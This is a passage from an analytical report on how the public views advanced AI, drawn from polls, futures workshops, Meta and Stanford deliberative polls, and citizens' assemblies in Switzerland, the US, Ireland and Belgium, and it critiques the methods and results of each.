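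The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute in the week to 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

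Many respondents had probably given the subject little thought, so the description they read matters. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined superhuman AI to respondents as far exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its examples included scientific discoveries that no human could make and strategic planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations". It also said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. This description is reasonably balanced, and respondents took both sides seriously: 66% rated an end to scarcity as a good reason to build superhuman AI, and the same share rated possible human extinction as a good reason not to.

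Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 79% of high scorers thought extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development (46%), as were people with low test scores (39%).

Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The 64% is a fairer summary, because the 95% includes people who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes and people who had no firm view.

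Other polls with similar wording have had similar results. In *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% agreed with prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Another 24% were unsure, compared with 14% who were unsure whether powerful AI needs a way for its operators to shut it down. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a summer 2025 survey, 67% favoured pausing work on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed with a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

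However, support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June on three policies, presented two at a time. The ban would cover any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe.

| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 20% |
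| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |

Advocates and opponents of a ban could both quote this poll accurately, using the first and last rows respectively. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters who picked the ban over no regulation were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated. That is plausible, but the last row doesn't show that voters want superintelligence built. A ban on everything stronger than today's AI is much broader than a ban on superintelligence, and 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it.

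All of these polls ask more about policy than about a vision of society. That makes the answers more useful to legislators, who vote on specific measures such as prohibitions.

### What a menu leaves out

*AI Principles* also shows how bundling affects answers. The pollsters gave voters five pairs of opposed statements, on human control, concentrated power, personal relationships, freedom and data rights, and liability. Between 69% and 77% chose the more cautious statement in each pair. The pollsters then offered a sixth pair that combined all these topics, and 80% chose the cautious side. If people accepted a package only when they agreed with every part, the package could not be more popular than its least popular part, which got 69%. Even allowing for small changes in wording, some voters must have chosen a general direction without endorsing each item.

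A researcher can use a conjoint experiment to separate the effects of the features in such packages. A computer assembles pairs of societies at random from a list of features, such as working hours, income and who owns the AI, and each respondent chooses between several pairs. Because the features vary independently, the analyst can estimate how much each one attracts or repels people. Using this method in the eighth Global Dialogue would show how much of the 52% came from the shorter hours. It would not reveal features the researcher left out.

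There is a reasonable case for menus, because respondents who write their own answers can avoid trade-offs and ask for full employment, endless leisure and low taxes all at once. The AI Policy Institute says that pollsters have rarely measured public preferences against the trade-offs involved, and it paired most of its options with the strongest objection to them. The Collective Intelligence Project made its menu less restrictive by having participants explain their choices and vote on each other's explanations. The undecided participant's objection to the choice itself emerged from these explanations and proved popular in the vote.

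### Building a future in a day

*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest recent attempt to let people build their own futures, a set of workshops held in July and August 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The organisers advertised through local communities and selected participants from those who registered, so that each group had a mix of genders, ages and levels of AI knowledge. The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany, and three and a half in Japan.

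After short talks about AI, participants split into groups of four to seven, each with a trained facilitator. They made a greeting card about their city using generative AI (genAI), which produces text, images and other content, to get a feel for the technology. They then read summaries of local news about AI, including failed trials, and picked education, public services or the arts as their topic. Each topic had a what-if question, such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?"

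The group wrote the direct consequences of this on sticky notes in the inner ring of a large diagram, then the consequences of those consequences in the next ring, and so on for up to four rings. When ideas ran out, the facilitator brought in cards about risks that researchers had found in existing systems. Participants voted on which consequences most deserved discussion, and rated how likely and how serious they were. The group used these ratings to derive an aim for society, and mapped who would benefit, who might lose, who should act and what could get in the way.

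The last step was backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the measures that would bring it about. Each group completed a sentence that began "In our desirable future scenario", then listed what would have to happen first. Backcasting is meant to connect a vision to the present, and sometimes it did. One Nigerian group, for example, proposed a new unit in the Ministry of Education to draft rules for the safe use of AI in schools.

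Participants in all three countries wanted AI to make something valuable more accessible, usually knowledge. They differed on what was preventing this and whom they trusted to deal with it.

| | Nigeria | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the groups chose | Education (5 groups) | Education (3), public services (1) | Education (2), public services (2), arts (1) |
| What AI should bring | Better learning despite the limits of the school system | Teaching and services that fit the individual | Personal teaching, simpler services, art that anyone can make |
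| Main concern about access | Cost, internet connections, awareness of AI | Digital skills and inequality | Digital skills |
| What government should do | Develop the country's own AI tools | Issue guidelines rather than regulations | Pass binding rules |
| Most trusted to make AI safe | AI companies (72%) | An international institute of experts (70%) | An international institute of experts (74%) |

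The Nigerians' trust in AI companies contrasts sharply with Americans' distrust of them in the Anthropic survey. Their trust may have more to do with the alternatives than with the companies themselves, since 93% of the Nigerian participants trusted their government institutions very little or not at all. The samples are also very small, and 54 of the 76 participants had a bachelor's degree. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that the groups represent their countries.

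The proposals lost much of their detail when the researchers merged them into one set of recommendations for all three countries. One recommendation is that governments adopt "adaptable regulations and guidelines", which would satisfy both the Germans who wanted binding law and the Japanese who didn't. The researchers kept one specific recommendation, that developers train models only on data whose owners have given explicit consent, with no exceptions. That would rule out the way companies have built most of today's large models.

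### How far people's imagination went

All 14 groups included generative AI in their future, and almost every participant said afterwards that it could be part of a desirable one. Hohendanner and colleagues find this notable because the worksheet said that groups didn't have to use the technology. But each what-if question was based on the premise that AI was already established, so a group could leave it out only by rejecting the premise it had been working on all day. Most participants had also arrived with a favourable view of AI.

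Some evidence suggests that the format leaves room for refusal, though few participants said no. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags describe the wider project, which involved 284 people in six countries, in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*. Some participants discussed facial processing, such as its use by the police, instead of generative AI. In the country with the least support, 75% said facial processing could be part of a desirable future, compared with at least 96% for generative AI.

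A more basic problem is that the futures people built look much like the present with fewer burdens. Pupils have a patient tutor, citizens file their requests more easily, and people without training can make art. The German groups imagined the most change, speculating that knowledge would become a public good and society more equal. Otherwise, schools and offices remain but work better. Many of the wishes in the magic-wand interviews were similar. The workshops' design must be partly responsible for their results, since the organisers handed out current news stories and asked about existing institutions. Nobody asked the groups who should own the AI or how people should live if it did all the work.

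Defenders of the method can reply that modest wishes are informative. Hohendanner and colleagues value laypeople for their local knowledge, and a developer in California could easily overlook the Nigerian groups' demand for tools that run on cheap devices and weak connections. People also may not lack imagination, but simply like much of their present life. Others value the process as much as the product. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) argues that taking part gives communities a sense of ownership over the future. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found that 20 of 59 works had used workshops to produce their scenarios. It quotes researchers who expect such workshops to help communities form their own pictures of the future, in place of those that institutions and markets supply. The what-if questions work against this hope, because companies are already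 promoting the idea of a personal AI tutor for every pupil.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), participants read scenarios of harm from generative AI in news media and work out who should do what about it. This probably produces more usable advice than asking people to imagine any future they like, but the advice is about avoiding a bad future, and people who agree on that may want quite different good ones. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about people's visions and values for AI agents. The two meant for the general public had only 14 participants in total, while the third had 43 officials, experts and representatives of industry and non-profits.

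Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, also worked with leaders from several sectors instead of the public. Participants first described desirable futures for open AI, meaning AI whose components other people can inspect, use and change, and then planned actions to reach them. Disagreements emerged during the planning, even though the participants knew the subject well. Some treated openness as a goal in itself and others as a means to something else, and they differed over whether it should be mandatory or depend on conditions. Laypeople who stop after describing a good future could easily have similar disagreements without finding out.

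## Deliberative polls: how opinions change after learning and discussion

In a deliberative poll, people can't easily overlook their disagreements, because organisers ask them about specific proposals and give them arguments on both sides. But this format doesn't leave participants free to imagine a future of their own. Nearly all deliberative polls on AI so far have dealt with current products and rules, so they are better evidence of how views on AI policy change with learning and discussion than of what kind of society people want.

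### The procedure

Meta has run a series of deliberative polls, called Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage of the October 2023 forum on how AI chatbots should treat their users.

YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 people from its volunteer panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, before they saw any briefing. About 5,500 were interested in joining an online discussion, and the organisers invited roughly 4,000 of them. The other 1,500 became the control group, who would answer the questions again without deliberating. Of the people invited, 1,545 took part, and 1,108 controls answered both questionnaires.

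An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which presented 38 proposals with arguments for and against. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten, moderated by software. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) explains that speakers wait in a visible queue, talk for up to 45 seconds each, and vote on when to move to the next topic. The software also prompts quiet members to speak and intervenes if someone is uncivil. Each group then wrote questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and the experts answered them in a session that all the groups attended. Afterwards, every participant filled in the original questionnaire again.

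Automatic moderation lets organisers run hundreds of groups, but it may put some people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people were less willing to join a deliberation if they learned that AI would help run it, though those who saw more benefit in AI were less deterred. A poll about AI on an AI-assisted platform could therefore attract too many people who already like AI.

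*DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how AI models influence their users' views, summarises Fishkin's aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The aim is to learn what individuals think, so the organisers don't ask the group to agree. If members had to vote by a show of hands, some would probably give way to keep the peace, and the organisers couldn't tell them apart from members who had changed their minds. People who answer in private have less reason to pretend. Private answers also preserve disagreement, which discussion sometimes increases. Goyal and colleagues found that participants in Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds ended up further apart on 39% of the questions.

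### Estimating the effect of deliberation

In a hypothetical deliberative poll, support for licensing powerful AI models rises from 40% to 58% among participants. Some of this 18-point rise may be due to reading the news or thinking about the first questionnaire, rather than to deliberation. Support also rises from 41% to 45% in a control group, which had the same news and questionnaire but did not deliberate. The organisers subtract this 4-point rise from the 18 and attribute the remaining 14 points to deliberation. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

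The estimate assumes that participants would also have moved by 4 points if they had stayed at home. Goyal and colleagues note that the organisers divide people into invited and control groups at random, which makes the assumption plausible at the start. But in 2023 only 39% of the people invited took part, whereas 74% of the controls completed the second questionnaire. People who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots are probably more curious about them than people who accept but don't attend, and might have read about them and changed their minds anyway. Of the people invited, the organisers sent the second questionnaire only to those who attended. If they had sent it to everyone they invited, they could have compared two complete random groups.

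Even a sound estimate measures the combined effect of briefing, discussion and experts, without showing which part mattered. It can also depend heavily on how opinions change in the control group. One proposal in 2023 would have let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. On a scale from 0 to 10, support fell by about 0.1 among German participants and by 0.57 among German controls, so deliberation was estimated to have raised support by 0.45. Discussion may have counteracted whatever made the controls more critical, but the controls' drop may also have been due to chance.

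Chang and colleagues made such comparisons for 36 items in each of the four countries. The table gives the estimated effect of deliberation on some of these items, in points on the 0-to-10 scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect, meaning one unlikely to appear by chance.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
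| Chatbots may use them if the user knows and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Chatbots should present international organisations' views even if these conflict with local ones | −0.55* | −0.09 | +0.49* | −0.25 |
| Chatbots should draw mainly on national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

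Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would have produced about seven, so deliberation did change opinions, but on most questions any effect was too small to detect. Chang and colleagues point out that an opinion people still hold after hearing the counter-arguments is also a considered opinion.

Part of the largest German effect, a rise on the question about national organisations, might have happened without any discussion. German participants started 0.7 points below the controls on that question, and when two groups from the same pool differ by chance, the gap tends to shrink at the next measurement. The largest Brazilian effect is more convincing because participants there also started about 0.7 points below the controls but ended even further below.

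The results on past conversations are the strongest, because opinion moved in the same direction in all four countries. They can also guide a chatbot company's design choices, since they support a history that users can see and delete over one that the company uses without telling them.

The average opinion can stay the same even when many individuals change their minds, for example if half the supporters of a proposal become opponents and as many opponents become supporters. To detect such changes, Goyal and colleagues checked, for every pair of people, whether the one who was more favourable before was still more favourable afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. On the typical question in 2023, it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, so about 34% of pairs swapped among participants and 31% among controls.

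Goyal and colleagues conclude from this difference, which appeared on 93% of the questions, that deliberation leads people to reconsider their positions. Yet the difference is small compared with the 31% of pairs who swapped without deliberating. Many respondents apparently had no firm opinion about how chatbots should behave and gave somewhat arbitrary answers both times. These results support Fishkin's criticism of ordinary polls at least as strongly as they support deliberation, his proposed remedy.

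In both forums, the control group's answers also became less spread out on at least 97% of the questions when they answered them a second time. So Chang and colleagues' finding that chatbot users and non-users became more alike during the 2023 forum isn't, by itself, evidence that discussion brought them together.

### What participants concluded about AI

In an early deliberative poll on AI, Sveinung Arnesen, Troy Saghaug Broderstad and colleagues, including Fishkin, asked Norwegians to consider government use of AI in deciding where to settle refugees, how to move people from welfare into work, and whom to release on parole. Participants became more supportive of using AI once they knew more about these cases, according to the abstract published by CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab. Because the study had a control group, it is better evidence that learning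 can increase support than a survey that only finds that knowledgeable people like AI more.

Meta's second forum, in 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed 19 proposals, with a control group of about 1,000. The participants preferred letting users actively choose what an agent remembers to having it remember by default or ask only once. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues.

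Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash then sponsored a poll together, the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part and discussed AI agents. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. In discussion they became more open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) also reports that people in both countries wanted agents suited to their culture, but wanted the agents to ask about it rather than infer it from their location or language. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of topics.

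These summaries of the Industry-Wide Forum give no percentages, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published detailed figures for another forum that Meta ran in the same month. In that forum, 319 Americans discussed glasses with built-in AI that can record their surroundings.

| Proposal | Support, before and after | Opposition, before and after | No opinion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
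| The glasses always observe and decide alone what to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
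| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |

The last column helps to explain the others. Support for glasses that ask first rose by nearly 5 points, but opposition rose too, because people who began with no opinion formed one. The average rating barely changed. Quoting only the rise in support would suggest that discussion had won people over. The rise in support for government rules in public places has a similar explanation, and the change in the average rating was again too small to rule out chance. By contrast, the average rating for letting workplaces and schools decide rose by 1.3 points out of 10. The lab compares participants with controls only at the start, so it isn't known how much deliberation contributed to any of these changes.

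Participants also answered some of the questions about a world ten years from now in which many people wear such glasses. This is the closest any of these polls came to asking about a future society, though the scenario changed only how popular the glasses were. Participants' answers about this future were similar to their answers about today. For example, 82.6% wanted the user to control recording in that future, compared with 85.5% today.

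Most of these polls asked what companies should do with their products, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one about the law. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI act, with control groups of 273 and 67. The act covered AI that makes predictions and decisions about people, but not AI that generates text or images. Participants considered its use in work, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use it.

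The question was timely because Colorado's legislature had just delayed the act after failing to amend it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the state has since replaced the act. But the groups were small. If people's first and second answers are moderately correlated, chance alone could shift an estimated effect on support by about 9 percentage points in the national sample and 18 in the Colorado one. An effect of 14 points, as in the invented example, would be distinguishable from chance in the national sample but could easily be noise in the Colorado one.

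### Whether the briefing steers people

The writer of a briefing can influence opinion through the choice of arguments, even if every sentence is accurate. Meta's results may reflect this influence. Since 2023, the lab has asked participants in ten national samples whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. In all ten, more people said so after the event than before, with increases ranging from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey.

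Siu took the 2023 increase as a sign of the value of informed discussion. Participants may also have come to like AI by using it, since the share who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points in each country that year. Or the briefing may have been too favorable to AI. The published increases can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't subtract any change among the controls.

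The organisers' main defence of the briefing is that outsiders vet it. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. Participants also write the questions for the experts, so an argument missing from the briefing can still come up. The 2023 results give this defence some support. After deliberating on the same agenda, Brazilians moved away from the proposal about international organisations while Spaniards moved towards it. A briefing that pushed readers towards one answer probably would not have had opposite effects. But the briefing could still have left out an argument that would have changed minds in both countries.

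Giving half the groups a briefing written by the sponsor's critics would directly test whether the source of the briefing affects their conclusions. The moderating software deserves similar scrutiny, since 20% of the American participants in the glasses forum agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

After deliberating, 79% of the glasses forum's participants could identify a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, up from 51%. For "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce, the share rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% knew what kind of data the models use, about the same as before. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving people's understanding of how AI works. Fishkin's ideal is an informed public, and these participants were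 only somewhat better informed. Their limited knowledge matters more for a question about whether a company can control its models than for one about who may record whom.

### Whether talkative people decide the outcome

A confident speaker can dominate a small group, and people with more education or status may find it easier to be confident. The queue and the 45-second limit are meant to keep anyone from dominating. In the glasses forum, more than 90% of participants agreed that everyone had the opportunity to take part.

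Goyal and colleagues studied 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation with 617 participants, organised with American colleges, on subjects such as a wealth tax and the election of the president. On average, 28% of a group's members said nothing on a given topic. An AI model rated each statement as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). Where a group's average rating was half a point higher, its members' opinions moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale. Even the silent members' opinions moved, by about 0.6 points.

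There is some evidence that this was persuasion. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their views with examples, though new arguments made no detectable difference. The silent members may also have conformed, by treating the mood of the group as evidence of what sensible people think. Answering in private gave them little reason to feign agreement, but it can't prevent this kind of conformity. Goyal and colleagues caution that the data don't prove that what people said caused the changes.

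If a group's mood does influence its members, it matters who is grouped together. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so the effects of particular groupings should roughly cancel out across more than a hundred groups. They may not cancel out in a small poll. The 52 participants from Colorado would fill only about five groups of ten, so one persuasive speaker could noticeably change the result.

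### Whether the changes last

Participants in Meta's forums filled in the second questionnaire after the event, while they still remembered the arguments clearly. Some of the changes in opinion may fade as people forget what they learned or go back to friends who disagree with them.

If the opinion changes faded, Fishkin could still be right about what people think when they are informed, just as a verdict may be right even if a juror forgets the evidence a year after the trial. Fading would matter more to a politician who relied on the result, because she would be defending a policy to voters who had never deliberated, with little help from the few who had. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether the judgements people form in deliberation influence how they later vote. This is a harder test than a questionnaire at the end of a weekend, because participants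 go through a whole campaign before they vote.

AI itself also changes over time. Before deliberating, 50% of the American participants in 2023 said AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38% in the 2025 sample. These were different people, but the 12-point gap is larger than the rise during either event (5 points in 2023 and 9 in 2025). Even if people's opinions about the chatbots of 2023 last, they may be a poor guide to what people would conclude about today's agents.

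### Who chooses the questions

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that people in a deliberative poll can choose only from a limited set of options that someone else has defined. When a company commissions the poll, the options tend to be about its products. The concern goes beyond one firm, since Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, examine projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

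The guiding questions of the Industry-Wide Forum assumed that companies would build AI agents. Meta lists them as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that the participating companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering while it developed agents. The lab has framed some of its own work similarly. Its *Understanding AI Adoption*, the programme for a July 2026 symposium with industry, includes the risks people perceive in AI but treats them as a matter of adoption, alongside strategies to address the obstacles to it.

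Participants in the glasses forum rated four statements about whether the glasses would help them do what they wanted or needed to do, in daily life or at work. After deliberation, no more than 39% agreed with any one of them. Yet when asked about public places, participants could only choose who should set the rules (individuals, companies, governments or the glasses' own AI) or choose to have no rules. Those who thought nobody should wear the glasses in public could at best choose governments and hope for a ban.

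Narrow questions are practical because a sponsor is more likely to get an answer it can use, whether or not it acts on it, when the question is within its power. Meta can change what its glasses record, but it can't decide how a country should share the wealth from AI. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum, argues that companies are already deploying agents and are therefore settling questions about them by default.

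Deliberative polls can also address broad questions. The Colorado poll was about legal limits on companies, and in 2024 Taiwan held a national deliberative poll on the integrity of information. An independent funder could commission one on whether anyone should build superhuman AI. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey opposed building it before it is proven safe, but probably few of them had heard an expert argue the other side. A deliberative poll would show whether most people still opposed this after hearing both sides.

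## Citizens' assemblies: recommendations from randomly selected panels

Members of a citizens' assembly must agree on a joint text, so they either settle their disagreements or choose wording vague enough to suit both sides. But they write their own proposals, whereas participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals written by others. Assemblies on AI have mostly proposed rules and public spending for the next few years. A Belgian panel that set out to write a vision only partly succeeded.

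### From invitation letters to a final text

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran the project with the University of Geneva.

The organisers chose the members in two lotteries. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and each person received a letter with a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were interested in the assembly and free on all four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political leaning. The weights corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. People with a university-level education, for instance, made up 49.2% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the assembly.

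The members spent much of the first weekend learning. Marcel Salathé, the centre's co-director, explained how AI works, two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation with them, and other experts gave presentations. Working in small groups, the members then listed the issues that mattered to them, and by the end of the second day they had eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five by merging some and no longer treating one as a separate theme. Five groups then each wrote objectives for one of the five.

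On the last day the groups drafted proposals, some for politicians and some for society. The whole assembly debated the drafts and voted when it had to choose between them, while members watched the wording change on a large screen. The centre counts 20 proposals, but the English version lists 19. That version gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell whether a proposal passed narrowly or unanimously.

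### A label for human work

In the Swiss assembly, a concern about recognising AI-generated content became a proposal to label human work. In the questionnaire, 77% of respondents were very or extremely worried about telling real information from AI-generated content, and 90% agreed that AI systems should always tell users when they are dealing with a machine. The assembly made the origin of content one of its five issues, and the group working on it set the objective "Label human creation". To society, the group proposed a label, for example "Swiss valid", that would include proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature. To politicians, it proposed that the federal government recognise the label and help spread it in Switzerland and abroad.

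The statement in the questionnaire put a duty on AI systems to identify themselves, whereas the label requires human authors to prove that they did the work. There is a practical case for this change, since swindlers won't label their fakes but honest illustrators have good reason to label their drawings. But a digital signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, so a person could sign a text that an AI wrote. The proposal makes it roughly clear what the assembly wanted, but leaves ministers with the hardest part, which is working out how to verify human authorship and how much help from AI a "human" work may contain.

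### The assembly and the survey

The assembly's proposals agree with the survey results on several points. Respondents most often named the Swiss government as the body that should be mainly responsible for governing AI (31%), and the assembly proposed a new federal office for AI. Respondents worried most about malicious use such as hacking (81%), and the assembly proposed a federal task force against cybercrime.

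The respondents and the assembly otherwise had quite different priorities. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 68% of respondents chose data protection as one of up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 41% chose ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40% chose the prevention of uncontrolled AI. Only about 17% chose preventing unemployment and about 10% equal access. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and another to access and education, while it combined data protection with ethics and the reliability of online tools in a single issue. None of its proposals deals directly with uncontrolled AI, though in the preamble it asks for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves.

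Deliberation may have changed what members thought was important. Members may also have chosen issues on which a Swiss office could act, or the 40 may have had different priorities from the start. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking members the priorities question again at the end and publishing both sets of answers. In the exit questionnaire, the average member reported a more favourable view of AI than before.

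### How members settle a disagreement

Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly in May and June 2026 on how its own government should use AI. Civic Genius, the organiser, mailed 15,000 letters. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* puts the number of members at 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, puts it at 29.

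The members met for three weekends, received $500 each and voted anonymously by phone. A recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 passed. Those that passed include a rule that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, legal recourse for residents whose data leaks, and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

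General wording made agreement easier. Members agreed that the county should audit its AI systems regularly, but when one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Members also resolved a dispute by choosing a weaker measure that still gave staff a clear instruction. They debated whether staff should disclose their use of AI in emails or stop using it for emails altogether, and they settled on disclosure.

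One recommendation was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". It got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, one short of the 80% needed to pass. The final report still lists it, because the organisers included proposals that got between 50% and 80% and described them as having "broad support".

Ireland's citizens' jury on AI in health care, which met from September to December 2024, also required 80% support, but it defined support more broadly. The 24 jurors rated each proposal "Love it, Like it, Live with it, Lament it, Loathe it", and the first three ratings counted as support (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). A proposal would therefore pass if every juror merely tolerated it, but fail if three-quarters loved it and a quarter lamented it. This is a sensible way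 to find policies that few people will oppose, but readers can't tell from the list of 25 recommendations which ones the jurors really wanted.

IPPOSI, which organised the jury, brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, announced that any adult living in Ireland could apply, and IPPOSI had the jurors drawn from 371 applications to match census data. IPPOSI didn't invite people by lottery, and those with a prior interest in AI or health care were probably more likely to apply.

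The jurors asked for a statutory regulator that could license AI in health care and penalise breaches. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that they also wanted a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and contingency plans for when AI systems fail. The process included a minority report for jurors who disagreed, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025).

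### A panel that was asked for a vision

In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, its foreign ministry convened 60 randomly selected Belgians for three weekends. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published the text that the panel approved as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The panel was asked how it viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brought for society, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. The organisers suggested that members discuss how AI might develop in the EU rather than recommend measures, because technical advice could soon be out of date.

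The members wrote nine "key messages" on subjects including work, education, deepfakes and global agreements. Most come with a list of "avenues to explore", which are effectively recommendations, such as a minimum age for some AI applications and an eco-label for AI systems.

The message on the economy comes closest to a vision. The panel reasoned that if people do fewer of the jobs, governments will need another source of money for social security, and it asked whether the current economic model would survive. It called a universal basic income "a valid avenue in a new economic model" and proposed taxing only the profits that companies make from AI. It preferred several competing European AI companies to a single champion, which would be a new monopoly. But the members added a disclaimer that they had not fully developed a vision on this subject, and they proposed a separate citizens' panel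 for it. One member thought the panel had little to say because its members knew less about economics. Another doubted whether the message belonged in the text.

The members nevertheless became more confident that people chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues, with average agreement rising from 3.8 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Their belief that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though the text calls for preparing for lost jobs and lower tax revenue.

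### Goals, principles, rules and spending

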